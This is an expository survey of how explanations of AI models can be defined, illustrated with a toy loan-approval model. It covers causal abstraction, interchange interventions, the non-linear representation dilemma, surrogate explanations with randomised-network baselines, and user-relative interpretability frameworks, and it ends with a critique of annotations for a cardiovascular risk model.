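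Halpern and Pass's choice of restriction also affects reasonable cases. Bob runs away from a bomb that he could have defused with a 100-digit code he doesn't know, and the bomb explodes. On the older definition, his running away caused the explosion, because he could have entered the right code. On the new definition, if C can only list values, the answer depends on what he would have entered had he stayed. That would almost certainly have been a wrong code, in which case his running away did not cause the explosion. This seems the better answer, but Halpern and Pass concede that the older definition does better if the code has a single digit.

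Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, base their definition on counterfactual explanations. They argue that a definition must also account for how strongly the listener already believes each fact that an explanation could offer. K alone separates only what a person considers possible from what she rules out, so it needs probabilities to represent a strong suspicion.

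### Who chooses the variables and K

The definition uses two sets of alternatives, but K makes only one of them explicit. Sufficiency concerns the contexts in K, while the test for a cause can change a variable to a value the person has ruled out. For someone who knows the applicant's whole record, K contains only (1, 0, 0), yet high debt counts as a cause because of what would happen in (1, 1, 0). An explainer should therefore report both K and the alternative values it used. Beckers's counterfactual explanations state the alternative values, while Halpern and Pearl's explanations cite only the actual ones.

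Causal models can help with grounding, because an equation can record how a column relates to the world. After the bank replaced G with E, the equation E = D xor G would show that paying off the debt also changes the third column. But the modeller chooses the variables, and this choice can create explanations. Halpern and Pearl describe a television that sometimes shows no picture for unknown reasons. The fault has no explanation until someone adds a variable for the mysterious cause, and that variable then explains it. They compare this to explaining events by gods. The bank could likewise define "poor risk profile" as high debt with no guarantor, and "she had a poor risk profile" would then meet every condition.

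Given the equations and K, a computer can check each condition. For actual causes, the number of possible witnesses grows exponentially with the number of variables. Urbaniak and colleagues avoid an exhaustive search by sampling witnesses and giving each candidate cause a score. They prove that, under certain conditions, the exact score is positive only for actual causes. Sampling can still miss a cause that has few witnesses. In Alice's case, the method ranks gender above credit when it uses witnesses and below credit when it doesn't.

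The equations are harder to check. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes that causal models are often unknown in practice, so researchers must estimate them from data or rely on experts.

K is harder still to establish for a real person. With only three yes/no features, there are 255 possible non-empty sets K, and few applicants could say which one describes them. A bank that guessed K would also have an incentive to assume that the applicant knew a lot, because under the news condition, it could leave out whatever she already knew.

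Using K to represent what a person knows also assumes that the person can reason without limit. Halpern (2025), in *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, notes that mathematical facts are true in every causal model, so a person represented by K automatically knows them all and none can be part of an explanation. He adds impossible worlds to solve this. Without an addition of this kind, an applicant who received the bank's full algorithm would count as knowing every decision it could make. The Court of Justice of the European Union, however, held that handing over the algorithm does not explain the decision.

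## Definitions that match a network to an algorithm

We know the equations inside a neural network exactly, whereas nobody can be sure of the equations that link an applicant's debt to her income. Anyone with a copy of the network can also set any of its internal values by hand. But a large network has so many of these values that a complete list explains nothing. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore try to show that a network implements some much simpler algorithm, and offer that algorithm as the explanation.

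The two loan programs described earlier make the same eight decisions. The first approves if both I and "D or G" are true, and the second approves if either "I and D" or "I and G" is true. A neural network that makes these decisions might implement either program or neither.

### Swapping values inside a network

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the theory of causal abstraction to define what it means to implement an algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

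Suppose a toy network makes the bank's decisions. Let V be 1 if the applicant has low debt or a guarantor, and 0 otherwise. The network's middle layer has two units, with activations

h₁ = 2I + V and h₂ = I + 2V

and the network approves if h₁ + h₂ is more than 4.5. The sum is 6 if I and V are both 1, 3 if only one of them is, and 0 if neither is, so the decisions match the loan table.

The first program has V as a variable, but neither unit contains V alone. We can recover it by combining them:

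I = (2h₁ − h₂)/3 and V = (2h₂ − h₁)/3

A reversible function like this is called an alignment map. It turns a layer's activations into new variables that we can match to the algorithm's. We test the match with an interchange intervention, which copies a variable's value from one input to another. For example, we can give the rejected applicant (1, 0, 0) the value of V from a donor (0, 1, 1).

1. The applicant's activations are (2, 1), which the map turns into I = 1 and V = 0.
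2. The donor's activations are (1, 2), which the map turns into I = 0 and V = 1.
3. Copying the donor's V gives I = 1 and V = 1.
4. Reversing the map gives the activations (3, 3). They add up to 6, so the network approves.

The same swap in the first program gives "1 and 1", which also means approval. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The eight applicants form 64 recipient-donor pairs, and with this map the accuracy is 64 out of 64.

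If we matched V directly to the second unit instead, the accuracy would be 61 out of 64, or 95%. This score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Copying nothing would score 81%, because most swaps don't change the program's decision.

The second program cannot match this layer under any alignment map. The applicants (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) both produce the activations (3, 3). If we set "I and G" to 0 in the second program, it still approves the first applicant but rejects the second. The network has the same activations for both applicants, so the corresponding intervention on this layer would give them the same output. Causal abstraction therefore distinguishes the two programs, even though they give the same output for every input.

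### A definition of mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the kind of explanation it seeks. A valid mechanistic explanation has four properties:

- Model-level: it explains the network itself, not a larger product that adds tools or a prompting strategy.
- Ontic: it cites things that really exist in the network, not just a convenient rule of thumb.
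- Causal-mechanistic: it traces how the input leads to the output step by step, without gaps.
- Falsifiable: it could turn out to be wrong.

"The network rejects people to prevent defaults" lacks the third property because it cites a purpose. "Most rejected applicants have high debt" lacks it too because it only reports a correlation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network which generalises to new cases must have learned some structure from its training data. They call the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of that structure the "ur-explanation", and they hold that there is only one. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. More formally, if the explanation implies the activations sᵢ at layer i and the network's actual activations are xᵢ, then for inputs in the chosen range

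sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i

Explanatory faithfulness is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs. Both loan programs are behaviourally faithful to the toy network, but the second is not explanatorily faithful.

A complete copy of the network would satisfy the formula perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can exclude it because they also want explanations to compress what they explain in a way that helps people understand it. They note that a zip file compresses data without obviously helping anyone understand it. A harder problem is that the first program's V is a single 0 or 1, whereas the layer contains pairs such as (2, 1). Comparing the two requires choosing an alignment map, and the formula doesn't limit the choice.

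### Any network can match any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that causal abstraction becomes trivial if any map between network and algorithm is allowed. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that performs the task, as long as the test uses only values that real inputs can produce, as interchange interventions do.

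1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units to assign one to each variable of the algorithm in the right order, with at least one left over in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

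The toy network violates the second assumption because it doesn't preserve which advantage an applicant has. This violation let us rule out the second program. But Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, transformers (the networks behind most language models) almost surely satisfy this assumption before training.

The proof is easiest to see with a network that gives all eight applicants different activations. Suppose we want to "show" that it implements the second program. We number the applicants from 1 to 8 in the order of the loan table and choose a map that writes the applicant's number into every new variable. The variables for "I and D" and "I and G" then each identify the applicant, so we can look up the right value for both.

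Now we take applicant 6, who is (1, 0, 1), and copy in the "I and G" variable from applicant 5, who is (1, 0, 0). One variable reads 6 and the other reads 5. This combination never occurs in normal operation, so we can choose which activations it stands for. The second program would reject, since both of its variables are now 0. We therefore choose unused activations that make the network reject. Activations are real numbers, so there are infinitely many to choose from, and we can do the same for every other combination.

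The network and the program now agree after every swap, but only because we looked up the program's answers while building the map. We could have done the same for any other program with the right outputs.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a network receives two pairs of objects and should output "true" if both pairs or neither pair contains identical objects. With linear maps, which only add and scale activations, two candidate algorithms matched the early layers much better than the third layer, which could suggest that the early layers contain the algorithm's variables. With non-linear maps, both algorithms matched all three layers almost perfectly, so the match no longer indicated where the variables were. In a network with random weights, the most complex maps still achieved a match of over 80%.

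They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. With a non-linear map, interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% for untrained, randomly initialised models of every size tested. The theorem does not cover these models, because it assumes that the network performs the task, so this result is purely experimental.

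The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so Sutter and colleagues suggest that a linear map can learn part of the task itself.

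### Which maps to allow

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that, on a loose enough definition, a physical object implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of that argument, but are inclined to keep the unlimited definition of implementation. That definition guarantees a form of control, since for every change to the algorithm, some operation on the network has the same effect. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation.

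Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation also lets us predict behavior beyond the cases already studied. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, and we explain this with an algorithm that compares the pictures in each pair and then compares the results. If she can tell "up" from "down", we would expect her to manage the task with arrows as well. A contrived match between the algorithm and the child would give us no reason to expect that. Geiger and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would do on variants of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

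They also point out that Sutter and colleagues failed to learn some of the maps that exist according to the theorem. In the task with four objects, results stayed at around 50% for the algorithm that copies the first object, while learning worked almost perfectly for the other two algorithms.

The better evidence for their reply is another result from Sutter and colleagues, in which the non-linear map failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. The map in the proof has the same weakness, because it needs the algorithm's answer for each combination in advance. A researcher can therefore fit a map on some swaps and test it on others, preferably of a different kind. How different they should be depends on what the explanation is meant to cover.

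The other option is to restrict the form of the map, which leads to what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but if we allow all maps, every algorithm fits. Small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols do store them non-linearly, but Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as non-linear and Geiger and colleagues count as linear but with more than one dimension.

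Neither team offers a general rule. Researchers had the same argument about probes, small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. A complex probe can learn the answer by itself, while a simple one can miss information that is there. Sutter and colleagues say that argument was never resolved. Testing a map on new cases seems a better safeguard than setting a fixed limit on its complexity, because the test penalises memorising but not non-linearity.

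### 45,702 explanations of one small network

Even without learned maps, one network can match many algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exactly one of the two inputs is 1", the relation that defined the bank's column E. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively in two ways.

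Researchers have used two methods to match a network to an algorithm. In the first, they looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that produce the right outputs with everything else removed. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that was consistent with the unit's activations. In the second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched the algorithms' variables with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%.

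| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits with perfect outputs | 85 |
| Consistent readings per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Consistent readings in total | 45,543 |
| Perfect matches for the two candidate algorithms | 159 |

Both candidate algorithms matched the network perfectly, each in several places. Together, the two searches produced 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible by the team's standard, which counts two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different units. The number of distinct algorithms is therefore smaller than 45,702. But since both candidates matched perfectly, a perfect score does not identify a unique algorithm.

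As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

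Nobody can search a large language model in this way, and these toy networks may be unusually ambiguous. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

### Whether to require a single explanation

These counts conflict with the idea that a model has one true explanation, or at least that current tests can find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that the ur-explanation is unique even if several candidates pass the tests. They also accept that it can be usefully described in many ways, and that the best explanation for a person depends on her concepts and on what she wants to do with it. For example, guaranteeing that a model is safe requires a more precise explanation than steering it roughly.

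One reason to want uniqueness is that people usually take an explanation to exclude others. If an auditor learns that the bank's network "first checks for low debt or a guarantor", she will assume that it does not compute "I and D" and "I and G" instead. If both descriptions pass the same test, passing it does not justify her assumption.

However, scientists often work without a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Two matches can also both be true of a network if each describes only what happens when someone changes certain units. They conflict when each is presented as *the* algorithm. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring simpler circuits still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good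 reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

Requiring uniqueness would probably leave most networks without any explanation. It seems better to require explainers to report the alternatives that passed the same test. If two explanations predict different effects from a further change to the network, a researcher can make the change and reject at least one. The choice between them matters little if they predict the same effects for every change that anyone cares about.

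### Explanations as answers to a set of questions

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions in its brain that seemed to respond to emotion, because the researchers had deliberately made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods have a similar problem, since many of them return plausible explanations for random networks. It proposes treating an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that answers questions about the network. Three choices define the task:

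- a distribution μ of questions, such as "What would the output be if this unit were 0?";
- a class of admissible explanations, such as circuits or linear maps;
- a discrepancy measure d, which says how wrong an answer is.

The questions can concern edits to a prompt, as in CHIVE, or changes to activations. The error of an explanation e is its average discrepancy over questions q drawn from μ:

L(e) = E_q[d(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

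The best explanation is the one with the lowest error in the class. If several are equally good, the task is not identifiable, and the researcher should report all of them.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is a special case. In the toy loan network, the questions are the 64 swaps, all equally likely, and the discrepancy is 0 if the network and the algorithm make the same decision and 1 if they differ. If the class only allows matching V to a single unit, the lowest possible error is 3/64. Allowing linear maps reduces the error to zero, so the single-unit class is too narrow.

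The choice of questions affects whether an explanation is unique. Suppose a network copies an applicant's income value (1 for high, 0 for low) into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. If we ask only about normal outputs, A alone, B alone, and both together are all perfect explanations. Preferring the smallest explanation still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. But if we also ask what happens when someone sets A to 1, the explanation that mentions only B wrongly predicts 0 for applicants with a low income. Asking the same question about B rules out the explanation that mentions only A, which leaves the one that includes both.

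Adding questions therefore either reduces the number of explanations that answer every question correctly or leaves it unchanged. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which questions will distinguish between the candidate explanations. A researcher could also choose the questions or the admissible class to favour a particular explanation. The proposal cannot prevent this, but it requires researchers to state their choices so that others can spot it.

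### Comparing with a random network

To avoid dead salmons, the researcher runs the same method on B copies of the network with randomised weights. The p-value, a measure of how easily chance could produce a score as high as the original's, is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

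*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such tests of linear probes, each with 100 randomised networks. The first two tests use the language model BERT, and the third uses a Pythia model.

| What the probe had to read | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | every layer much better | no layer significantly better |
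| Each word's part of speech | better | only the middle layers significantly better |
| The coordinates of a named place | much better | clearly better by the final layers |

In the second test, much of the information about parts of speech was already in the embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the first layer. It survived a pass through random layers, so finding it later does not show that the trained layers computed it. In the third test, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. The trained layers raised this figure slightly, while random layers lowered it to about 38%.

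Given these results, this probe's success is weak evidence that BERT has learned something about film reviews, though BERT may have done so. Even if a probe passes the comparison, it may read information that the network never uses for its output.

The same comparison would have revealed the problem with non-linear alignment maps. In the task with two names, every random network scored 100%, so no trained network could have scored higher, and p would have been 1. The linear maps would probably have given a lower p, since they came close to a perfect match only in the trained model.

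### How matching definitions meet the four requirements

Every interchange intervention compares two inputs, so the reference set consists of the inputs from which the researcher draws these pairs. Causal abstraction does not specify which inputs to use, whereas the surrogate definition makes them part of μ. Neither definition lets the rejected applicant ask why she was treated differently from a particular neighbour, although μ could include such a question.

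These definitions are strongest at handling changed conditions, although they don't cover changes in the world. They do cover changes to internal steps, which sufficient reasons and feature attributions ignore, so they can distinguish the two loan programs.

These definitions are weaker on grounding. An alignment map links the algorithm's variables to activations, but not to anything outside the network. Neither a logical proof nor a perfect score on the swaps would show that the bank had replaced the guarantor column with E.

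Each swap is a test that an explanation can fail. But if researchers may choose any map after seeing the results, the claim that a network implements a certain algorithm can hardly fail. Running the test requires access to the network's activations as well as its outputs.

Non-triviality may need to be a fifth requirement, because the map from the proof meets the original four but explains nothing. We could build such a map for any other algorithm with the same outputs. The map comes with a set of inputs, identifies the part of the network each variable refers to, and predicts the result of every swap, and a single wrong output would refute it. It is also a sound translation in the earlier sense, because on normal inputs "I and G" is true of exactly the applicants with a high income and a guarantor.

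Stricter versions of grounding and testability would exclude it. Grounding should fix what each variable refers to before anyone looks up the results the explanation is meant to predict. The proof breaks this rule by using the program's answers to decide what each new combination stands for. A test should count as evidence only if a network without the proposed mechanism would probably fail it. Random networks passed when the maps were non-linear, so passing should not count as evidence in that case.

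With these two changes, the requirements imply non-triviality, so a fifth is unnecessary. A fifth would exclude the same map, but it would not give researchers a way to avoid building another one. The stricter versions do, because they require researchers to fix the map first and then test it on new swaps and on control networks.

The result resembles the condition that Günther and colleagues set for explanations of outputs, which is that the recipient must be able to rule out at least one candidate model. The claim that some map matches this network to the second program rules out no network that satisfies the theorem's assumptions, but the claim that a particular linear map does so rules out many, including the toy network.

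## Definitions that include the audience

An algorithm with a thousand variables could match the bank's network perfectly and pass every test on new swaps, but the applicant would learn nothing from it because she couldn't follow it. Some researchers conclude that a definition of explanation has to include who the explanation is for and what that person wants to do with it.

### Explanations for a person and a purpose

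Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, consider the question "Why is that car red?" Three answers could all be true: the car reflects light with a wavelength of 625 to 740 nanometres, someone painted it red, and the dealer had only red cars. A physics class needs to hear about the wavelength, while a police officer looking for a blue car with that number plate needs to hear about the paint.

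On their account, a reason is an explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, enables the person to act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. "The algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a reason why the bank refused a loan, but it doesn't help the applicant understand how the refusal came about. Zhong likewise holds that explanations are not purely objective, because they depend on the recipients' beliefs and background knowledge.

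Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the opposite idea, that neural networks contain explanations that researchers can extract. The two views can be combined, because the bank's network does the same thing whoever asks about it, but which of the many true statements about it answers a question depends on who is asking.

One worry is that anything could then count as an explanation for somebody. Besold and Uckelman discuss people who believe that thunder is Zeus throwing thunderbolts. For these believers, the account is relevant and suggests something to do, such as making a sacrifice. Besold and Uckelman reply that it is an explanation but a bad one, because it is so far from the truth. This seems too generous, and it fits poorly with the condition that explanations be approximately true. They leave open how much truth is enough. The half-true rule "approve if income is high and debt is low" would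 probably qualify, since it is relevant, helps the applicant to act and is right about seven of the eight cases.

They also conclude that nobody can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else, because people's beliefs are private. That would mean no regulator could check the bank's letters, but a regulator can test at least part of what applicants have understood by asking them to predict the model's other decisions.

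### Whether a universal definition is possible

Murphy claims that there will never be a universal mathematical definition of interpretability. As Barbiero and colleagues present the argument, interpretability depends on the user and the task, and researchers have produced long lists of desirable properties instead of agreeing on principles. Barbiero and colleagues reply that a universal definition can account for the user by including the user as a variable.

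The reply is sound but limited. Whether a flat is affordable depends on the tenant, but "the rent is below a third of the tenant's income" is the same definition for everyone. However, applying it requires knowing the tenant's income, and a person's way of reasoning is much harder to find out.

The same group has described its definitions differently over time. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) calls its definition "not universal". *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for building theories of interpretability from premises about a particular kind of user. Changing the premises gives a different theory, much as changing Euclid's postulates gives a different geometry. If that is right, researchers may agree on a general form, but Murphy's doubt still applies to any definition specific enough to use.

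### Predicting the model through a translation

The basic condition in Barbiero and colleagues' framework is inference equivariance. It formalizes the idea that a model is interpretable to someone who can predict its outputs. Because the person and the model may use different terms, there are two routes from a record to a decision in the person's terms.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| record (1, 0, 0) | → model f → | output 0 |
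| ↓ translation τ | | ↓ translation τ |
| "high income, high debt, no guarantor" | → person's reasoning h → | "reject" |

We can run the model and translate its output, or translate the record and let the person work out the decision. The diagram commutes if both routes lead to the same result for every input:

τ(f(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every x

In this sense, the model is interpretable to her if the diagram commutes for at least one way of reasoning h available to her. The two routes agree on all eight records if h is the full loan rule, but they disagree on (1, 0, 1) if h is the half-true rule, because the model approves that record and she would reject it. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* treats interpretability as a matter of degree, so the model is still partially interpretable to her if the diagram commutes for only some inputs.

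The condition is easy to satisfy if the bank can choose the translation. Suppose it translates both "approve" and "reject" as "decided". Someone who always answers "decided" then predicts every translated output correctly, so every model passes.

The bank can't merge inputs as freely as outputs. If it translated both high and low debt as "has a debt record", the applicants (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) would have the same description but different decisions, so no reasoning from that description could get both decisions right. Inference equivariance therefore prevents the bank from hiding differences between inputs that affect the translated output, but not from hiding differences between outputs. Preventing that requires the translation to be sound as well, as described earlier. Translating "approved" as "decided" is not sound, because "decided" is true of all eight applicants and "approved" of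 only three.

A definition also needs soundness to exclude swapped names. The loan rule treats low debt and a guarantor alike, so the diagram still commutes if the bank calls the debt column "guarantor" and the guarantor column "low debt". The applicant would predict every decision correctly, but if told that a guarantor was missing, she might look for one when the file already included one. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* gives a similar example with the Latin words for "zero" and "one", and notes that choosing between such translations requires information beyond the commuting diagram.

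### Fewer cases to check

A 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions (about 1.3 × 10³⁰), and inference equivariance must hold for all of them. Barbiero and colleagues therefore add a second condition, information invariance. It requires a compressed description Z that contains much less information than the input X but just as much about the output Y. Once we know Z, knowing X doesn't help us predict Y.

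In the loan model, V (low debt or a guarantor) can replace D and G. If all eight applicants are equally common, a full record contains 3 bits of information and the pair (I, V) about 1.8, but each contains the same 0.95 bits about the decision. An auditor using the pair has four cases to check instead of eight. For an image summarised by ten yes/no concepts, the number of cases falls to 1,024.

The 1,024 checks reduce the work less than they appear to, because they cover only the step from concepts to output. They don't establish whether the model assigns "round" to the right images, which is a question about all 2¹⁰⁰ images. An explanation based on compressed concepts therefore needs separate evidence for the decision rule and for the concepts.

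Information invariance can also be satisfied trivially. The shortest description that preserves everything about the decision is the decision itself, so Z could be "the model approves this person". The step from Z to the output is then simple, and everyone understands the word "approved". Barbiero and colleagues exclude models whose output copies one part of the input, and applying the same rule to Z would exclude this case.

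### What a person can reason about

Even a perfect set of concepts doesn't help if the person can't follow how the model combines them. Structural invariance requires the model to belong to a class that she can reason about. The example from Barbiero and colleagues is a model that usually outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, the relation known as XOR:

P(Y = 1) = σ(α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β)

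Here σ is the function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A student can only add up weighted inputs, as in σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). A researcher can also use a term that starts to count once both inputs are present:

σ(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃ max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + b)

The researcher can reproduce the model exactly with a₁ = a₂ = α, a₃ = −2α and b = β. The student can match the first three rows of the table below only with w₁ = w₂ = α and b = β, and these values give the wrong answer in the last row. The table uses α = 4 and β = −2.

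| x₁ | x₂ | Model | Researcher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.998 |

The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student. But the student would easily understand the loan model. They could reach the right decision in all eight cases by giving two points for a high income, one for low debt and one for a guarantor, and approving the loan at three or more points.

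The student's failure also depends on which concepts the student knows. If the student learns the concept "exactly one of the two", the XOR model becomes a weighted sum of a single input. A fixed class of models is therefore a poor description of a person who can learn new concepts, and teaching a new concept may be the best explanation available.

Structural invariance also concerns what a person could understand, whether or not she does. The applicant may be able to use the point system without knowing that it is the bank's rule. A bank could satisfy Barbiero and colleagues' definition of an interpretable model without telling her anything. An explanation has to show her which of the many rules she could use is the one the model follows.

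The successor theory describes a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary and limited time or computing power. Its three premises are that the model and user agree on the concepts, that the output depends only on those concepts, and that the model combines them in ways the user can handle. It tests agreement on a concept by changing an object and checking the model's score. If the change makes the object larger in the user's view, the model's score for "size" must rise too. The bank's column E, which is 1 for applicants with exactly one advantage, would fail this test under the name "guarantor", because E falls from 1 to 0 when someone with low debt finds a guarantor.

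### Explaining a model part by part

Merry, Riddle and Warren, in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, specify the audience less formally, but they describe in detail what a complete explanation must contain. Besides the loose general definition quoted earlier, they offer a stricter test based on annotations. An annotation has three parts:

- a subgraph, meaning some of the model's computing steps and the connections between them;
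- a hypothesis about what this part of the model does, in words that people can understand;
- evidence that the hypothesis is true, such as a derivation or an experiment.

One annotation could cover the loan program's first step, which computes "D or G". Its hypothesis would be "this step checks for low debt or a guarantor", and its evidence would be the results for all four combinations of D and G. If the program also used the result to set an interest rate, the annotation would leave out part of what the step does unless it also covered that connection or treated the step as two separate steps.

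Structural coverage means that annotations cover every step. Compositional coverage means that further annotations explain how the steps combine. For example, knowing that one step computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure doesn't tell us whether the model adds or multiplies the two risks. Under the test, a model is inherently explainable if valid annotations achieve both kinds of coverage and build up to an annotation of the whole model.

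This becomes difficult for a linear regression with 10,000 features. Each coefficient is easy to annotate, and "all 10,000 features combine additively" is a true account of how they fit together, but Merry and colleagues call that account "formally valid but explanatorily vacuous". They would want to group the features into meaningful clusters, which may not exist.

The example shows that the coverage rules allow a single annotation to cover an entire neural network, with the hypothesis "this network decides whether to lend" and a log of its decisions as evidence. The annotation covers every step and leaves no parts to combine. Only the separate requirement that the audience understand the explanation and that it serve its purpose could exclude this annotation, and that requirement has no formal test.

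A better rule than banning annotations of whole models would require the hypothesis to be specific enough to predict the subgraph's output from its input. A ban would exclude "approve if income is high and the applicant has low debt or a guarantor", which is a good explanation and fits only one of the 256 possible decision tables. The better rule would allow that annotation but exclude "decides whether to lend", which fits all 256.

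Merry and colleagues present their test as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable. Yet they conclude that dense neural networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, are not inherently explainable. They argue that a network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, and therefore 2³³⁶ sets of connections to search for meaningful parts. A large search space doesn't mean that nobody can find those parts, because many efficient methods never examine most of the possibilities. In the tiny networks that Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively, the difficulty was that too many parts had a plausible interpretation.

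### An explanation of a heart-risk model

Merry and colleagues apply their test to PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. Its developers fitted it to data from 401,752 patients. It uses 12 features and three interactions between them, with separate coefficients for women and men:

risk = 1 − S₀^exp(η)

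S₀ is the probability that a person with average or reference values goes five years without an event such as a stroke. η adds up the effects of the patient's differences from those values. For women, S₀ is 0.9832, so a woman with those values has a five-year risk of about 1.7%. Smoking multiplies exp(η) by 1.86, which raises her risk to about 3.1%.

The explanation has 12 annotations for the features, four for groups such as demographics and treatment, and one for the whole model. An AI tool drafted it, and the team revised it and checked it against the original publications. It is intended for academics with experience of predictive models, not for patients.

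Some of the annotations are wrong by their own evidence. The one on smoking states that former smokers have a 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked, but the ratios it lists as evidence are 1.09 for women and 1.08 for men, or 8–9%. The annotation on diabetes states that the disease roughly doubles the risk at age 40. With the coefficients it gives and the average age of 56.1 for women, the ratio is

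exp(0.544 − 0.0223 × (40 − 56.1)) ≈ 2.5

For men it is about 2.2. A reader with a calculator can find these errors, which counts in favour of the format. But the errors are also evidence against the claim that PREDICT has a full set of valid annotations, although the numbers would be easy to correct. Merry and colleagues also suggest that readers act as verifiers, and that their acceptance of the case study is evidence that the framework works, but this evidence is weak if readers don't do the arithmetic.

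The annotation on blood-pressure medication raises a different problem, because it makes a claim about patients that the model's coefficient can't support. If a woman with average blood pressure takes this medication, PREDICT's estimate of her risk goes up by about 40%. The annotation is right that the pills don't cause this increase, since doctors prescribe them to people who are already at higher risk. But Merry and colleagues require evidence only that a hypothesis is true of the model. A hypothesis that also makes a claim about the world should come with separate evidence for that claim.

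### Success as the absence of contradictions

*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) considers an explanation successful if it gives the recipient a coherent mental model, meaning one that further observations of the AI's behaviour don't contradict.

People often fill gaps in an explanation with assumptions. For example, a tool may report that the concept "whiskers" played a part when a classifier labelled a photo of a cat as a carnivore. A viewer will probably assume that the classifier recognised the cat's whiskers, but it might have mistaken long blades of grass for them. The viewer would be surprised by the classifier's output for a photo with similar grass and no whiskers. According to Jacovi and colleagues, every type of method they examined leaves out something that people need, such as what caused the AI to represent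 a concept or what the alternative was.

This account treats explanation as a process, so a contradiction is not a failure. Suppose the applicant reads "debt −1/2, guarantor −1/2" and assumes that she needs both low debt and a guarantor. If she can enter changed records herself, she will find that the model approves (1, 1, 0), and she can correct her mental model. This is a good argument for letting people test a model instead of sending them a single letter.

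Jacovi and colleagues consider an explanation successful if a reasonable search finds no contradiction, and they leave it to society or regulators to decide how much searching is enough. They don't require the explanation to be correct, arguing that the true reasoning of an AI system is often unknown and that people accept each other's explanations without a guarantee.

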